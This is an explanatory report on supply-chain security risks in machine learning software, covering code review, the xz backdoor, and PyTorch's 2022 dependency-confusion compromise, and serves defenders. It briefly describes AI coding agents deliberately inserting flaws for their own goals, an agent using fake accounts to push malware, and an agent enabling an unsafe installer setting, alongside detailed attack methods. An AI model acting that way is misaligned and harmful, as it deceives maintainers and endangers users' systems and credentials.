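# Security risks of AI-written code in machine learning infrastructure and open-source packages

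## How code gets into machine learning systems

A machine learning system is mostly ordinary software. The model at its centre is a large file of numbers, but code prepares the data, runs the training that sets those numbers, delivers the finished model to users and scores it on tests. Companies and volunteers publish much of this code openly, and outsiders can propose changes to it. A growing share of these proposals comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run commands and propose changes over many steps. AI-written code is code that a model generated, whether or not a person then read it. Like any code, it can contain security flaws, which may end up in the software that trains and tests later models.

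*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects with documented production use, including at least one for each job in a typical system. The projects list 4,664 dependencies, which are packages they need in order to run. Counting the dependencies of those dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the chosen projects, there are nearly four more in their dependencies. The true total is probably higher, since the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

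### From a pull request to a training cluster

Suppose a contributor finds a faster way to compute one operation in PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks. The contributor copies the project's code from GitHub, which hosts it, and edits a few files. They save the edits as a commit, which records the changes and the author's name. They then open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code that someone with merge rights accepts or rejects.

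A draft guide by PyTorch (2023) describes how the project reviews and accepts code changes. Project members look through new pull requests every day and assign reviewers. All but the most trivial changes should address an existing bug report or feature request, and the maintainers of that part of the code usually have to agree first that they want it addressed. Maintainers are people who can accept changes into a project or publish its releases. They are often busy, so the guide encourages contributors to remind them every two business days. When the reviewers are satisfied, one of them merges the change into the main copy of the code.

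Continuous integration (CI) machines also check the change. They automatically build, test and often publish a project whenever its code changes. To publish, they hold secrets such as the publishing token, which lets its holder upload new versions of a package. An attacker who controls a CI machine can add code that no reviewer ever saw, and as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the result will still carry a valid signature because the project's legitimate build system produced it. These secrets sometimes grant more access than the machines need. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a report from the developers' forum of Keras Tuner, a tool for adjusting training settings, about CI tokens with permission to write to everything. An attacker who compromised one dependency in the pipeline could have used those tokens to take over the repository and release malicious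 packages.

A merged change then waits for a release. For version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) set 7 August 2026 as the last day for merging. In the week of 10 August, the release managers were to create a release branch, a separate copy of the code that receives corrections while development continues on the main copy. They scheduled the last release candidate for the week of 24 August and the release for 2 September. If a change was merged on 7 August, testers had 26 days to notice a fault before the public received it.

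On release day, the finished files go to a package registry, a public service from which people install packages by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. PyTorch's release instructions call for care at this step because the team can upload the files for a given version to PyPI only once, so fixing a mistake found afterwards requires a new version.

The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes two forms in which Python packages are distributed. A source distribution contains the source code, and a wheel contains files ready to unpack. When only a source distribution is available, the installer, pip, may have to run a build step on the user's machine, so code from the package can run before the user has used it. A wheel avoids that step, but a wheel for a project like PyTorch consists largely of compiled machine code, which hardly anyone reads. Users trust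 that it was built from the source code that reviewers saw. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package, gives them a way to check.

The last steps happen privately, inside an AI company. An engineer lists PyTorch among the packages that a training job needs, and pip downloads it along with all its dependencies. A careful engineer keeps a lock file, a list of exact package versions and their cryptographic hashes, so that every install gets the same files. The engineer usually installs everything once into a container image, a bundle of system files, libraries and packages that each machine in the cluster starts from. These images are often built on other images. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no single list then includes every package inside, and that when the chip maker NVIDIA updates one of its shared base images, the update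 reaches both the training jobs and the serving machines built on it. Finally, the contributor's edit runs on perhaps thousands of processors, alongside the training data and the company's cloud credentials.

### The layers of a machine learning system

What a bad change can do depends on where in the system it lands.

The framework, such as PyTorch or Google's JAX, carries out the arithmetic of training. At each step it measures the model's error on a batch of examples, works out how each of the model's numbers contributed to that error, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. A fault in the framework can corrupt a training run without causing a crash or a warning, which is called a silent error. For example, if the code weights some examples wrongly, training continues and the error still falls, but the resulting model is worse, or worse in one respect. Repeating the run is a poor check because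 two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different numbers, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain. A mismatch between the original run and the repeat is therefore not evidence of tampering.

GPU kernels and communication libraries sit below the framework. Kernels are small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors, and communication libraries, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, combine results from many processors. Kernel code is hard to review because it manages memory by hand and runs thousands of operations at once. Its flaws may be numerical errors or classic security holes. One discussion that Nguyen and colleagues studied, about the kernel-writing language and compiler Triton, listed several known vulnerabilities that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory.

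A serving engine such as vLLM loads the finished model and answers users' requests. Every prompt and reply passes through it, so a malicious change to its code could send copies to someone else. The engine also picks the kernels that run the model, and those choices can change the numerical results even if the model file stays the same.

Evaluation libraries such as HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness run a model through tests and compute its scores. Their code is comparatively simple, but companies use the scores to decide whether to release a model, and some of the tests check for dangerous behaviour. A bad change to the code could falsify a score. For example, an error in how the library reads answers might cause it to record a refusal when an unsafe model had fulfilled a request. Inspecting the model would not reveal the error, because the error is in the library.

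Ordinary packages make up the rest. They read files, send web requests, parse text or format logs, and have no particular connection to AI. They are an obvious target for theft because a Python package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it and can read whatever passwords and access keys that program can read. Many systems also share the same packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) cites a study of the packages around PyTorch and TensorFlow, another framework, in which Tan and colleagues found that a significant number of projects rely on a small set of critical packages. Developers raised problems with the security of dependencies in 24% of the 753 posts that Nguyen and colleagues analysed by hand. Nguyen and colleagues also describe an attack on Ultralytics, a package for computer vision. Attackers published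 versions that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners, and users raised the alarm after noticing that the package on PyPI did not match the public source.

### Who causes the harm and where it enters

The Ultralytics case was a supply-chain attack, meaning it reached its victims through software they trusted and installed. Such software can also cause harm without an attacker.

Most flaws are honest mistakes, by people or by agents. Others come from outsiders, who may steal a maintainer's password, publish a package with a misleading name, or spend years earning a project's trust, as the person behind the 2024 xz backdoor did. A backdoor is hidden code that gives someone access or control the user did not grant. An AI agent could also add a flaw on purpose, to pursue a goal its users did not set. Sabotage is any flaw put into code on purpose, whether by an outsider or an agent. If an outsider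 tricks an agent into writing harmful code, the outsider is the source of the harm and the agent is a tool, like a hijacked CI machine.

We also need to establish the stage at which the harm got in. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, labels the points of attack from A to I and gives a real case for each. These points fit into four broader stages.

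| Stage | What happens there | A case from SLSA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Source | People or agents write, review and merge changes | An attacker broke into the server holding the code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious commits |
| Build | Machines turn the source into packages | Attackers planted a program on the build platform of the software company SolarWinds, which altered each build |
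| Release | A person or machine with the right credentials publishes the package | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the store from which users of Codecov, a testing tool, downloaded it |
| Install | A user or agent chooses a package and downloads it | An attacker uploaded a package with a name much like that of Browserify, a JavaScript tool |

The stage at which an attack occurs largely determines which defence could have stopped it. Code review covers only the source stage. Reviewers at PHP and SolarWinds, however good, had no chance to see changes that bypassed review. According to SLSA, each dependency also has its own source, build, release and install stages, as do its own dependencies. In the attack on event-stream, a JavaScript package, the attacker controlled a harmless-looking dependency and published a malicious version of it without updating its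 public source, so anyone who inspected that source would have found nothing wrong.

### What changes when an agent is the author

The most obvious change is the volume of AI-written code. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Reviewers' time has not grown to match. Assessing one vulnerability report takes one to eight hours, according to *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), and AI tools can send a project hundreds at once. Some projects have responded by restricting who may contribute. Chiang (*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, 2026) thinks this helps with the volume but does not resolve the question of trust. The malicious releases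 of xz and of the npm packages infected by Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program, came from accounts that already had publishing rights.

Agents also write code that looks right. Reviewers have long taken clumsy style or a muddled description as a hint that the author did not understand the problem, but a model's output seldom has either. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that models present flawed code with full confidence, and that nobody can be certain of recognising an AI-made contribution.

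Reputation also gives maintainers a reason to be careful. Under PyTorch's governance rules, people earn the right to change the code by contributing over time, and they hold that right as individuals, so a company cannot buy it. A maintainer who merges something reckless could lose a position that took years to gain. An AI agent has no such position to lose, and the person who submits its work, who does, may not have read the code closely. How much protection is lost is debatable, since the xz attacker built a good reputation in order to carry out the attack and was willing to lose it.

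A single model writes code for many projects. GitHub's Copilot agent alone had made 1.13 million commits in 85,739 projects by October 2025, according to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). A human programmer's bad habit affects only the few projects they work on, but if a model tends to omit a certain check, the omission can appear in thousands of places. An attacker who spots the pattern once knows what to look for elsewhere. Defenders can search for it too, and the model's developer can correct it in the next model.

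### Why a reviewer often cannot tell sabotage from a bug

Some malicious code is easy to recognise. A text-formatting package has no innocent reason to collect passwords and send them to an unknown server. Malicious flaws that look like ordinary errors are harder to identify. For example, a function in an evaluation library might count a blank reply as a refusal. A tired programmer, an agent that misread the specification, or someone who wanted a model to pass its safety test could have written exactly the same code. A pull request does not record what the author knew or wanted.

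The standards have the same problem. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* defines the integrity of source code as a match between the changes and the intent of the software's producer, but describes an organisation's intent as "difficult to define". In practice, a project can verify that the right people approved a change, which is a weaker check than verifying that it matches the producer's intent. Reviewers can also approve flawed changes. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* cites a case in which researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, and two-person review caught most but not all of them.

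A reviewer who spots the flaw can reject it without knowing why it is there, but what to do next depends on the motive. If the flaw is a bug, the project corrects the line and perhaps adds a test. If it is sabotage, the project has to withdraw the author's access, re-examine everything else the author contributed and work out who installed the affected versions. To choose between these responses, maintainers need evidence from outside the code, such as the history of the account, other changes with the same effect or, where the author was an agent, the log of the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote down.

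## The xz backdoor of 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that includes liblzma, a library other programs load. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the project mostly alone and without pay. Linux distributions use it to unpack software. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages relied on it, according to research cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In early 2024, Collin's co-maintainer, known as Jia Tan, published two releases containing a backdoor. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

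### Becoming a maintainer

Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, which Cox considers harmless even in retrospect. Collin first merged one of Jia Tan's patches in February 2022. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) says the name "Jia Tan" is presumably a pseudonym.

In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Jia Tan's patches were stalled, although Collin had already merged four of them. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow, said he had too little time, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar replied that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. On 8 June Collin told the mailing list that he had long-term mental health problems and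 reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Cox lists seven messages from these two accounts, all within two months. He thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control, partly because many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's mailing lists, commits and GitHub activity and found similar patterns of behaviour among several accounts, but no direct link between them.

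Jia Tan then gained control in stages:

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's GitHub organisation |
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the address that receives bug reports |
| By 30 December 2022 | The right to merge changes directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Responsibility for a release, the first that Collin did not build |
| 20 March 2023 | Bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with unusual inputs |
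| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

Jia Tan earned this trust mostly through real work. Przymus and Durieux classified every line Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translations than program code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and reviewed other people's patches, some fairly complicated, with reasonable competence. Collin had been doing these jobs himself and struggling to keep up.

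The first change the backdoor needed came in June 2023 from an account named Hans Jansen. The change made one calculation slightly faster, and Collin reworked it before Jia Tan merged it. Cox notes that it could have been innocent. However, Jansen has no other presence on the internet and returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version.

### Why reading the repository was not enough

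The attack targeted the SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to remote machines. The server does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report to systemd, which starts and stops services. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, so code in that compression library could run inside the SSH server. Anyone with a particular secret key could use the backdoor to run commands on the machine without logging in.

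Part of the backdoor was in the public repository. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan merged several files that looked like test data but contained compiled code. Compression libraries need damaged and unusual files for testing, and a person cannot check such files by reading them. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project had documented that many of its test files were made by hand and had no more readable source. The files Jia Tan merged did nothing on their own, as Collin explains on the incident page of his project, Tukaani (2024).

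The script that activated them was in the release archive. When a project publishes a version, a maintainer packs the source code into an archive and usually signs it. The archive often contains files that the repository lacks, such as ready-made configuration scripts, which spare users from installing the tools that generate them. On 24 February, Jia Tan published the archive for version 5.6.0 with an altered build script. When Debian or Fedora built a package from that archive, the script added the hidden code to the library, which didn't happen in packages built from the repository. The signature on the archive was genuine because Jia Tan was entitled to make releases.

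Distributions had reasons to use these archives. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) points out that the practice is older than Git, the system most projects now use to record changes, and that an archive records exactly what the maintainer meant to release. NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, usually uses snapshots that GitHub generates from the repository. It could not do so for xz, because building from a snapshot requires a tool that itself depends on xz. NixOS therefore shipped the malicious version too, but its SSH server was not exposed because it did not load liblzma.

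Comparing the archive with the repository is difficult because the two normally differ a great deal. In the clean version 5.8.1, released in 2025, one generated configuration script alone adds 26,434 lines that are not in the repository. Kekäläinen (2025), in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, concluded that a careful Debian packager using the best available tools could not reasonably have noticed the attack. Scripts like the altered one often appear in new releases, and their language is hard to read even when the code is harmless. Kekäläinen found one clue that an expert might have caught, an implausibly high version number at the top of the file. Checking every such file against the copies in other packages would also have exposed the change, but he considers that an unreasonable amount of work.

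### Five weeks in circulation

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its unstable branch, where new packages arrive first, on 26 February, and to its testing branch on 5 March. On 4 March, users of Red Hat's distributions began to see errors that the backdoor caused in Valgrind, a tool that detects improper use of memory. Jia Tan published a false explanation, replaced the test files with corrected ones, and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March.

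On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, which would have cut the connection to the SSH server. The systemd project merged the change on 5 March, but distributions had not yet adopted it. Cox mentions a theory by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that the attacker knew the change was coming and sped up the schedule. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora packager in February, and on 25 March Jansen asked Debian to update, with support from other accounts that nobody could trace. Debian did so on 27 March.

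Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day. He explained in a comment on the news site LWN (andresfreund, 2024, in *A backdoor in xz*) that he was running speed tests when he saw the SSH server using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that it should have rejected at once. Many accounts say a slow login alerted him, but he found the half-second delay only when he measured it. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, timed a failed login at about 0.3 seconds with the clean library and 0.8 with the malicious one.

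He gave a fuller account on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024). He was testing a colleague's patch that slowed one kind of PostgreSQL work by 1 to 2 percent. With a difference that small, any other activity on the machine mattered. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, traced the SSH server's activity to liblzma. That made no sense to him, because a login should not involve compression. He recognised the same names from a Valgrind error that had appeared in his PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier. He had been unable to explain the error and had set it aside because he was travelling.

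Freund attributed the discovery to "a lot of coincidences". He was running a pre-release version of Debian on a machine open to the internet, where strangers constantly try to log in, and he happened to have seen both symptoms. Many people in that position could have found nothing, but Freund had spent about 15 years on PostgreSQL, much of it on performance, and he kept returning to a problem that had little to do with his task. He was also misled when he first tried to reproduce the fault using GitHub's snapshot of the source, which was clean. Even so, he doubted he would have investigated at all without the earlier Valgrind error.

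Kekäläinen believes the backdoor would probably have gone unnoticed for months or years if it had not slowed SSH. It might not have stayed useful that long, since the change to systemd would have closed its route into the SSH server as distributions adopted that change.

When Freund published his warning, the malicious versions were mostly in pre-release distributions. They had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40. OpenSUSE had distributed them too, according to Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025). In its assessment of 2 April 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024), a copy of the public vulnerability record. Debian halted its package builds to rebuild its build machines, and Red Hat reinstalled or rebuilt all its own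 systems running the affected Fedora versions.

In August 2025 Binarly, a security company, reported that 12 Debian container images with the backdoor were still available from Docker Hub, a public store of container images. It found more than 35 affected images in total, including those other people had built on top of the 12, after searching only a small part of the store. Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but the maintainers left them up. The company accepts that the practical danger is limited, because an attacker would need the secret key and access to a container running an SSH server. Still, a team that built on one of these images would have installed the malicious library long after every distribution had withdrawn it.

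### Would more reviewers have caught it?

Since Collin worked almost alone, an obvious remedy is to involve more people. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes review by several parties, along with checks on where code came from and trial runs in an isolated environment. Lins and colleagues discuss requiring a second person's approval before anyone can merge a change. Jia Tan committed the malicious test files straight to the main branch, so this rule would at least have required someone else to look at them first.

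This person probably would not have objected. Kekäläinen thinks only another xz developer could have noticed something wrong, because Jia Tan added test data without the test code that would normally come with it. But according to the review that Collin later published on the Tukaani website, the project's test script automatically picks up any file placed in that directory, so new data did not necessarily need new code.

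Jia Tan worked on xz with another developer, Collin. *Closing the Chain* (2025) says Collin was on a break from the internet when Jia Tan added the backdoor, but Collin's own review suggests otherwise. He recalls discussing other changes with Jia Tan in the last days before the 5.6.0 release and again on the day of 5.6.1. He also recalls making a technical remark in January that gave Jia Tan a good excuse to update part of the backdoor. Nothing suggests that Collin examined the malicious files closely, but he knew the code better than anyone and was following the project at the time.

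Collin also appears to have missed a piece of sabotage. In late February, a change to the build files added a stray character that switched off a feature limiting what the xz program can do if someone takes it over. The commit record lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks he probably overlooked the error, and Collin's review found no sign that anyone had forged commits in his name. Collin had spent two years correcting small slips in Jia Tan's honest work, including misspelt settings and copying errors, so one more would hardly have stood out.

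Reviewers at other projects also accepted Jia Tan's changes. In November 2021 libarchive, another compression project, accepted a patch that replaced a function for printing text with a less safe one. Lins and colleagues are unsure whether the patch was related to the xz attack. In July 2023 Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to stop testing xz with the feature that Jansen had contributed. An automated check confirmed that the request came from a maintainer of xz and marked it as ready to merge, and a reviewer soon approved it. A Google engineer later explained that each project decides which parts of its code the service tests. The reviewer had no particular reason to doubt a maintainer's request.

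These reviewers all looked at proposed changes to source code, but the script that activated the backdoor was in the archive. Developers disagree about how much this mattered. In *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a thread on a Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from Git, the attacker would have put the script there too. Another developer answered that more people now build and test from Git, which might have helped. In *A backdoor in xz* (2024), on LWN, mdeslaur doubted that anyone would have noticed the script in the repository, and thought the mismatch with the archive had made it easier to find. A reader replied that the attacker must have expected the archive to attract less attention. That seems reasonable, but extra attention to the repository might still not have been enough.

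Another option is to require several people to approve each release. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring signatures from two of three designated people. The paper tests the signing mechanism in simulations but not on a reconstruction of the xz case. A second signature would help only if the second person inspected the archive before signing. An attacker who can invent supportive accounts might also get one of them appointed as a signer.

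More reviewers might have caught the backdoor, but only if some of them had examined the archive or the compiled library. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Simon Josefsson calls auditing every archive in a distribution "hard and boring work for humans" and would rather automate the work of comparing archives with their source. Reproducible builds, which produce identical output from identical source, are one way to do this.

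Language models may help detect malicious changes in the compiled library. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 compared the compiled liblzma from version 5.6.0 with an older one and correctly classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as benign when it used its own summaries, but as malicious when it used GPT-5's. The backdoor had been widely known for over a year by then, so the models may have learned about it in training. The result is encouraging, but a release that nobody has written about would be a fairer test.

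### The labour behind the attack

The attack lasted 29 months from the first patch to Freund's report. In that time Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Jia Tan also handled releases, reviews and correspondence. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits, so almost all of the visible effort went into ordinary maintenance.

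As part of the clean-up, Collin reviewed nearly three years of Jia Tan's contributions commit by commit and checked the translations separately. He published a first draft of his review in mid-April 2024 and the finished version on 29 May, the same day as new, clean releases. He judged most of Jia Tan's work sound. He also removed the feature Jansen had contributed, although it remains unclear whether Jansen meant it as a real improvement or as part of the attack.

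Przymus and Durieux argue that automation could make the next attack of this kind take less effort. Jia Tan already seems to have relied on it. The commits show signs of a grammar checker, of compiler warnings used to find easy fixes, and of translation software for languages that Jia Tan probably did not know. A language model could do more of this work and generate believable contributions to build false credibility. The argument is strongest for documentation, translations and small repairs, which made up most of Jia Tan's output and drew little scrutiny.

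Persuasion is harder to assess. The known pressure on Collin consisted of seven short messages, which cannot have taken long to write, but he and Jia Tan also talked in private, and Przymus and Durieux had no access to those conversations. The messages worked partly because Collin was tired and ill and had maintained xz alone for years, and because Jia Tan was there to offer help. An AI agent has since used fake accounts to try to get malware merged, so people are no longer the only ones attempting this part of an attack.

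Przymus and Durieux attribute the difficulty of detecting the attack in large part to the long time spent building trust. But their argument about automation concerns the effort of making contributions, and they do not examine whether an agent could maintain one identity and one hidden purpose for over two years.

Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody earns a reputation from work they did not do. This would work for contributors who disclose their tools, but an attacker has no reason to do so. They also suggest watching how a contributor's skills and activity change over time. Jia Tan's record looks odd in hindsight, with rapid shifts in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on a small project. But as they acknowledge, a skilled and enthusiastic volunteer often looks the same.

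## Dependency confusion and the PyTorch nightly compromise

The xz attacker worked for more than two years to gain the right to publish a package that others trusted. Dependency confusion takes far less effort because the attacker needs no position in the target's project. The attacker uploads a package to a public registry under the same name as one the target keeps on its own server, and the target's installer downloads the attacker's package instead. In December 2022, this affected people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions built daily from the project's latest code.

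### How the wrong package wins

Suppose a company called Alder keeps its own package, alder-metrics, on a private index, a server that lists packages in the same format as PyPI. The newest version there is 1.4.0. Alder's engineers also need public packages, so they set pip to search both the private index and PyPI. An outsider who learns the package's name uploads an unrelated package to PyPI under the same name and numbers it 50.0.0. The next time an engineer asks for alder-metrics without giving a version, pip installs the outsider's package because 50.0.0 is higher than 1.4.0.

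According to its documentation, pip searches every location the user lists, gives none of them priority, and picks the best match by version number. If two indexes offer the same version, pip treats the copies as interchangeable, so asking for exactly 1.4.0 does not guarantee that the file comes from Alder's server.

*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to fix dependency confusion, traces the problem to the lack of a single set of names for Python packages. Each index has its own names, so whoever controls alder-metrics on one index has no claim to it on another. Installers nevertheless merge all the indexes into one list. They cannot stop doing this because some users want it, for example when a second server holds a copy of PyPI or adds builds for a particular type of computer.

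### Birsan's disclosure

In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan announced that he had used this method to run his own code inside dozens of companies. Willison (2021) reports in *10th February 2021* that Birsan found the weakness in the installers for JavaScript, Python and Ruby packages. Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) puts the number of companies at 35, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Netflix, Tesla and Uber.

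Birsan had permission to test the security of all 35 companies, according to CyberTalk (2021). He earned more than $130,000 in bug bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws. Shopify and Apple each announced rewards of $30,000, and Laptop Mag's *Someone hacked into Apple, Microsoft and PayPal* mentions single payments of up to $40,000.

Attackers had long registered misspellings of popular package names and waited for someone to make a typing error. Birsan's attack didn't need one because his targets' systems downloaded his packages automatically, as Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* points out.

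Within a week, others had copied him by publishing more than 275 npm packages named after companies' private components, according to a report quoted in TechBeacon's *Lesson from supply chain attacks*. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* explains that the installers' rules did not change, so each company had to correct its own settings. In pip, a company could do this by replacing PyPI with its private index instead of using both.

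### The false torchtriton

PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which contained the Triton compiler. PyTorch published torchtriton only on its own nightly index, which it designed for use alongside PyPI. In December 2022, someone registered the unclaimed name torchtriton on PyPI.

PyTorch (2022) said that pip installed the false torchtriton because PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. That conflicts with pip's documentation, which describes no order of precedence. Safety's *PyPi* (2023), an entry in a database of vulnerable packages, lists the false torchtriton as version 3.0.0, so pip probably installed it because it had the higher version number.

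People who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the false package. The PyTorch team learned of it at about 4:40 pm GMT on 30 December and published a warning the next day. The stable releases, which most people use, did not depend on torchtriton, so they were not affected.

Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* reports 2,386 downloads. The number of machines that lost data may have been much lower, because the malicious program ran only when code loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. A single CI machine can also download the same package many times.

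On machines where it ran, the program collected:

- the names of the machine, the current user and the working directory, along with some network settings
- the list of user accounts
- all environment variables, which often hold access keys for cloud services
- the user's Git settings and SSH keys, the files that let a person log in to other machines without a password
- up to 1,000 other files from the user's home directory, each smaller than about 100 kilobytes

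Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* reported that the program also took password hashes, but Ducklin's *PyTorch*, an article for the security company Sophos, notes that the file lists accounts and contains neither passwords nor hashes. Ducklin was more worried about the SSH keys, because people who install nightly builds include PyTorch's own developers and programmers at companies that build on it, and some of their keys give access to build, test and production servers. He also found that the program disguised the data so weakly that anyone who recorded the network traffic could have read it.

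### Research or theft?

The uploader had written on the package's PyPI page that it was not the real torchtriton and was meant to discover dependency confusion. Few victims would have seen this, since pip does not show that page during installation. A notice on the website that received the data falsely described the program as sending only details such as the machine's name and working directory.

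On 1 January the uploader apologised in a statement that SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* reproduces. They wrote that in earlier investigations the names of the machine, user and directory had often not been enough to identify the affected company, so this time they had decided to collect more, a decision they called wrong. They said they had reported the problem on 29 December to Facebook, where PyTorch began, had offered to hand over the package, and had received no reply. They also said they had reported the flaw to other affected companies and deleted all the data.

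The bounty reports are the best evidence for this account, because a thief would have had little reason to file them. Yotam Perkal of the security company Rezilion accepted that the uploader had not meant harm, but thought they had crossed an ethical line. Tzachi Zornstain of Checkmarx, another security company, said that calling yourself a researcher doesn't give you permission to copy secrets. The need to identify victims might justify collecting an email address from a Git settings file, but it hardly justifies copying private keys. The uploader also lacked the permission that Birsan had obtained. Some of the affected companies invited security reports, but nothing suggests that individual users of the nightly builds had agreed to take part.

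Even if the uploader meant no harm, users couldn't be sure their keys were safe, because nobody outside could confirm that the uploader had deleted the data or that no one had intercepted it. Ducklin advised users of the nightly builds to consider replacing their SSH keys even if they found no sign of a compromise.

Defenders can often tell little about an author's purpose from a package alone. In April 2022 the security company Snyk published *Targeted npm dependency confusion attack caught red-handed* (2022), which reported malicious npm packages aimed at particular companies. Ten days later another security firm, Code White, explained that it had published the packages to simulate an attack for its clients. Until then, defenders had to treat them as hostile.

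### PyTorch's response

PyTorch told users to uninstall the affected packages and published a command that checked for the malicious file. It removed every nightly build that depended on torchtriton and renamed the dependency pytorch-triton. It also registered a placeholder package on PyPI and asked PyPI's security team for control of the torchtriton name.

A placeholder takes little effort and is effective, but it protects only one name. In *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user asked whether the project would now check automatically whether any of its other package names were free on PyPI. Before the attack, such a check would have found that torchtriton was unregistered. It would not help with names that language models invent, because maintainers cannot know those names in advance.

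### Why machine learning projects use several indexes

*PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024) explains why machine learning projects, unlike many other Python projects, often cannot get everything they need from PyPI. PyPI limits the size of the files it accepts, and PyTorch publishes separate builds for different GPU libraries. According to Stufft, a wheel's labels do not describe a machine's GPU well enough for pip to choose the right build. Projects therefore put these builds on separate indexes, and users have to select an index by hand. Anyone who uses such an index alongside PyPI creates the arrangement that Birsan exploited.

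Nightly builds add to the risk. Developers can add a new dependency to a nightly build before anyone thinks to register its name on other package indexes. People install nightly builds to get the newest code, so they are also less likely to pin every package to a version they have already checked.

PyTorch's indexes also carry older copies of common packages such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. By default, uv, a newer installer from the company Astral, takes a package only from the first index that has it. If a project needs a recent NumPy and uv finds an old one on PyTorch's index first, the installation fails. Arampatzis's guide to installing PyTorch, *uv*, describes a setting called "unsafe-best-match" that solves this by making uv compare the versions on every index. However, the setting also brings back the risk of dependency confusion, and a coding agent told to get the installation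 working might well turn it on.

### What had changed by 2026

PEP 708 was the most ambitious attempt at a general fix. Under it, an installer that found the same name on two indexes would stop with an error unless the indexes had declared that both packages belonged to one project. Python's packaging developers provisionally accepted the proposal in 2023, on condition that pip, PyPI and at least one other index implement it, but only PyPI did. Three years later, Moore (2026) rejected PEP 708 for this reason in *Proposal*, a discussion on the Python developers' forum.

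Few project owners had used the feature correctly. A PyPI administrator reported in the same discussion that project owners had made 880 entries, most of which linked to source code. Only 13 pointed to another index, and seven of those came from a single user. Another participant said that supporting the feature in installers brought little benefit until indexes like PyTorch's adopted it, and that adopting it brought the indexes no benefit until installers supported it.

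Developers have since turned to index priority, in which the installer searches indexes in a fixed order instead of pooling their contents. Astral's *Package indexes* explains that uv does this by default and searches PyPI last. In December 2022, an installer with index priority that searched PyTorch's nightly index before PyPI would have found the genuine torchtriton and ignored the fake one. Pip's documentation still described pooling in August 2026, although Moore says that pip's developers plan to add index priority.

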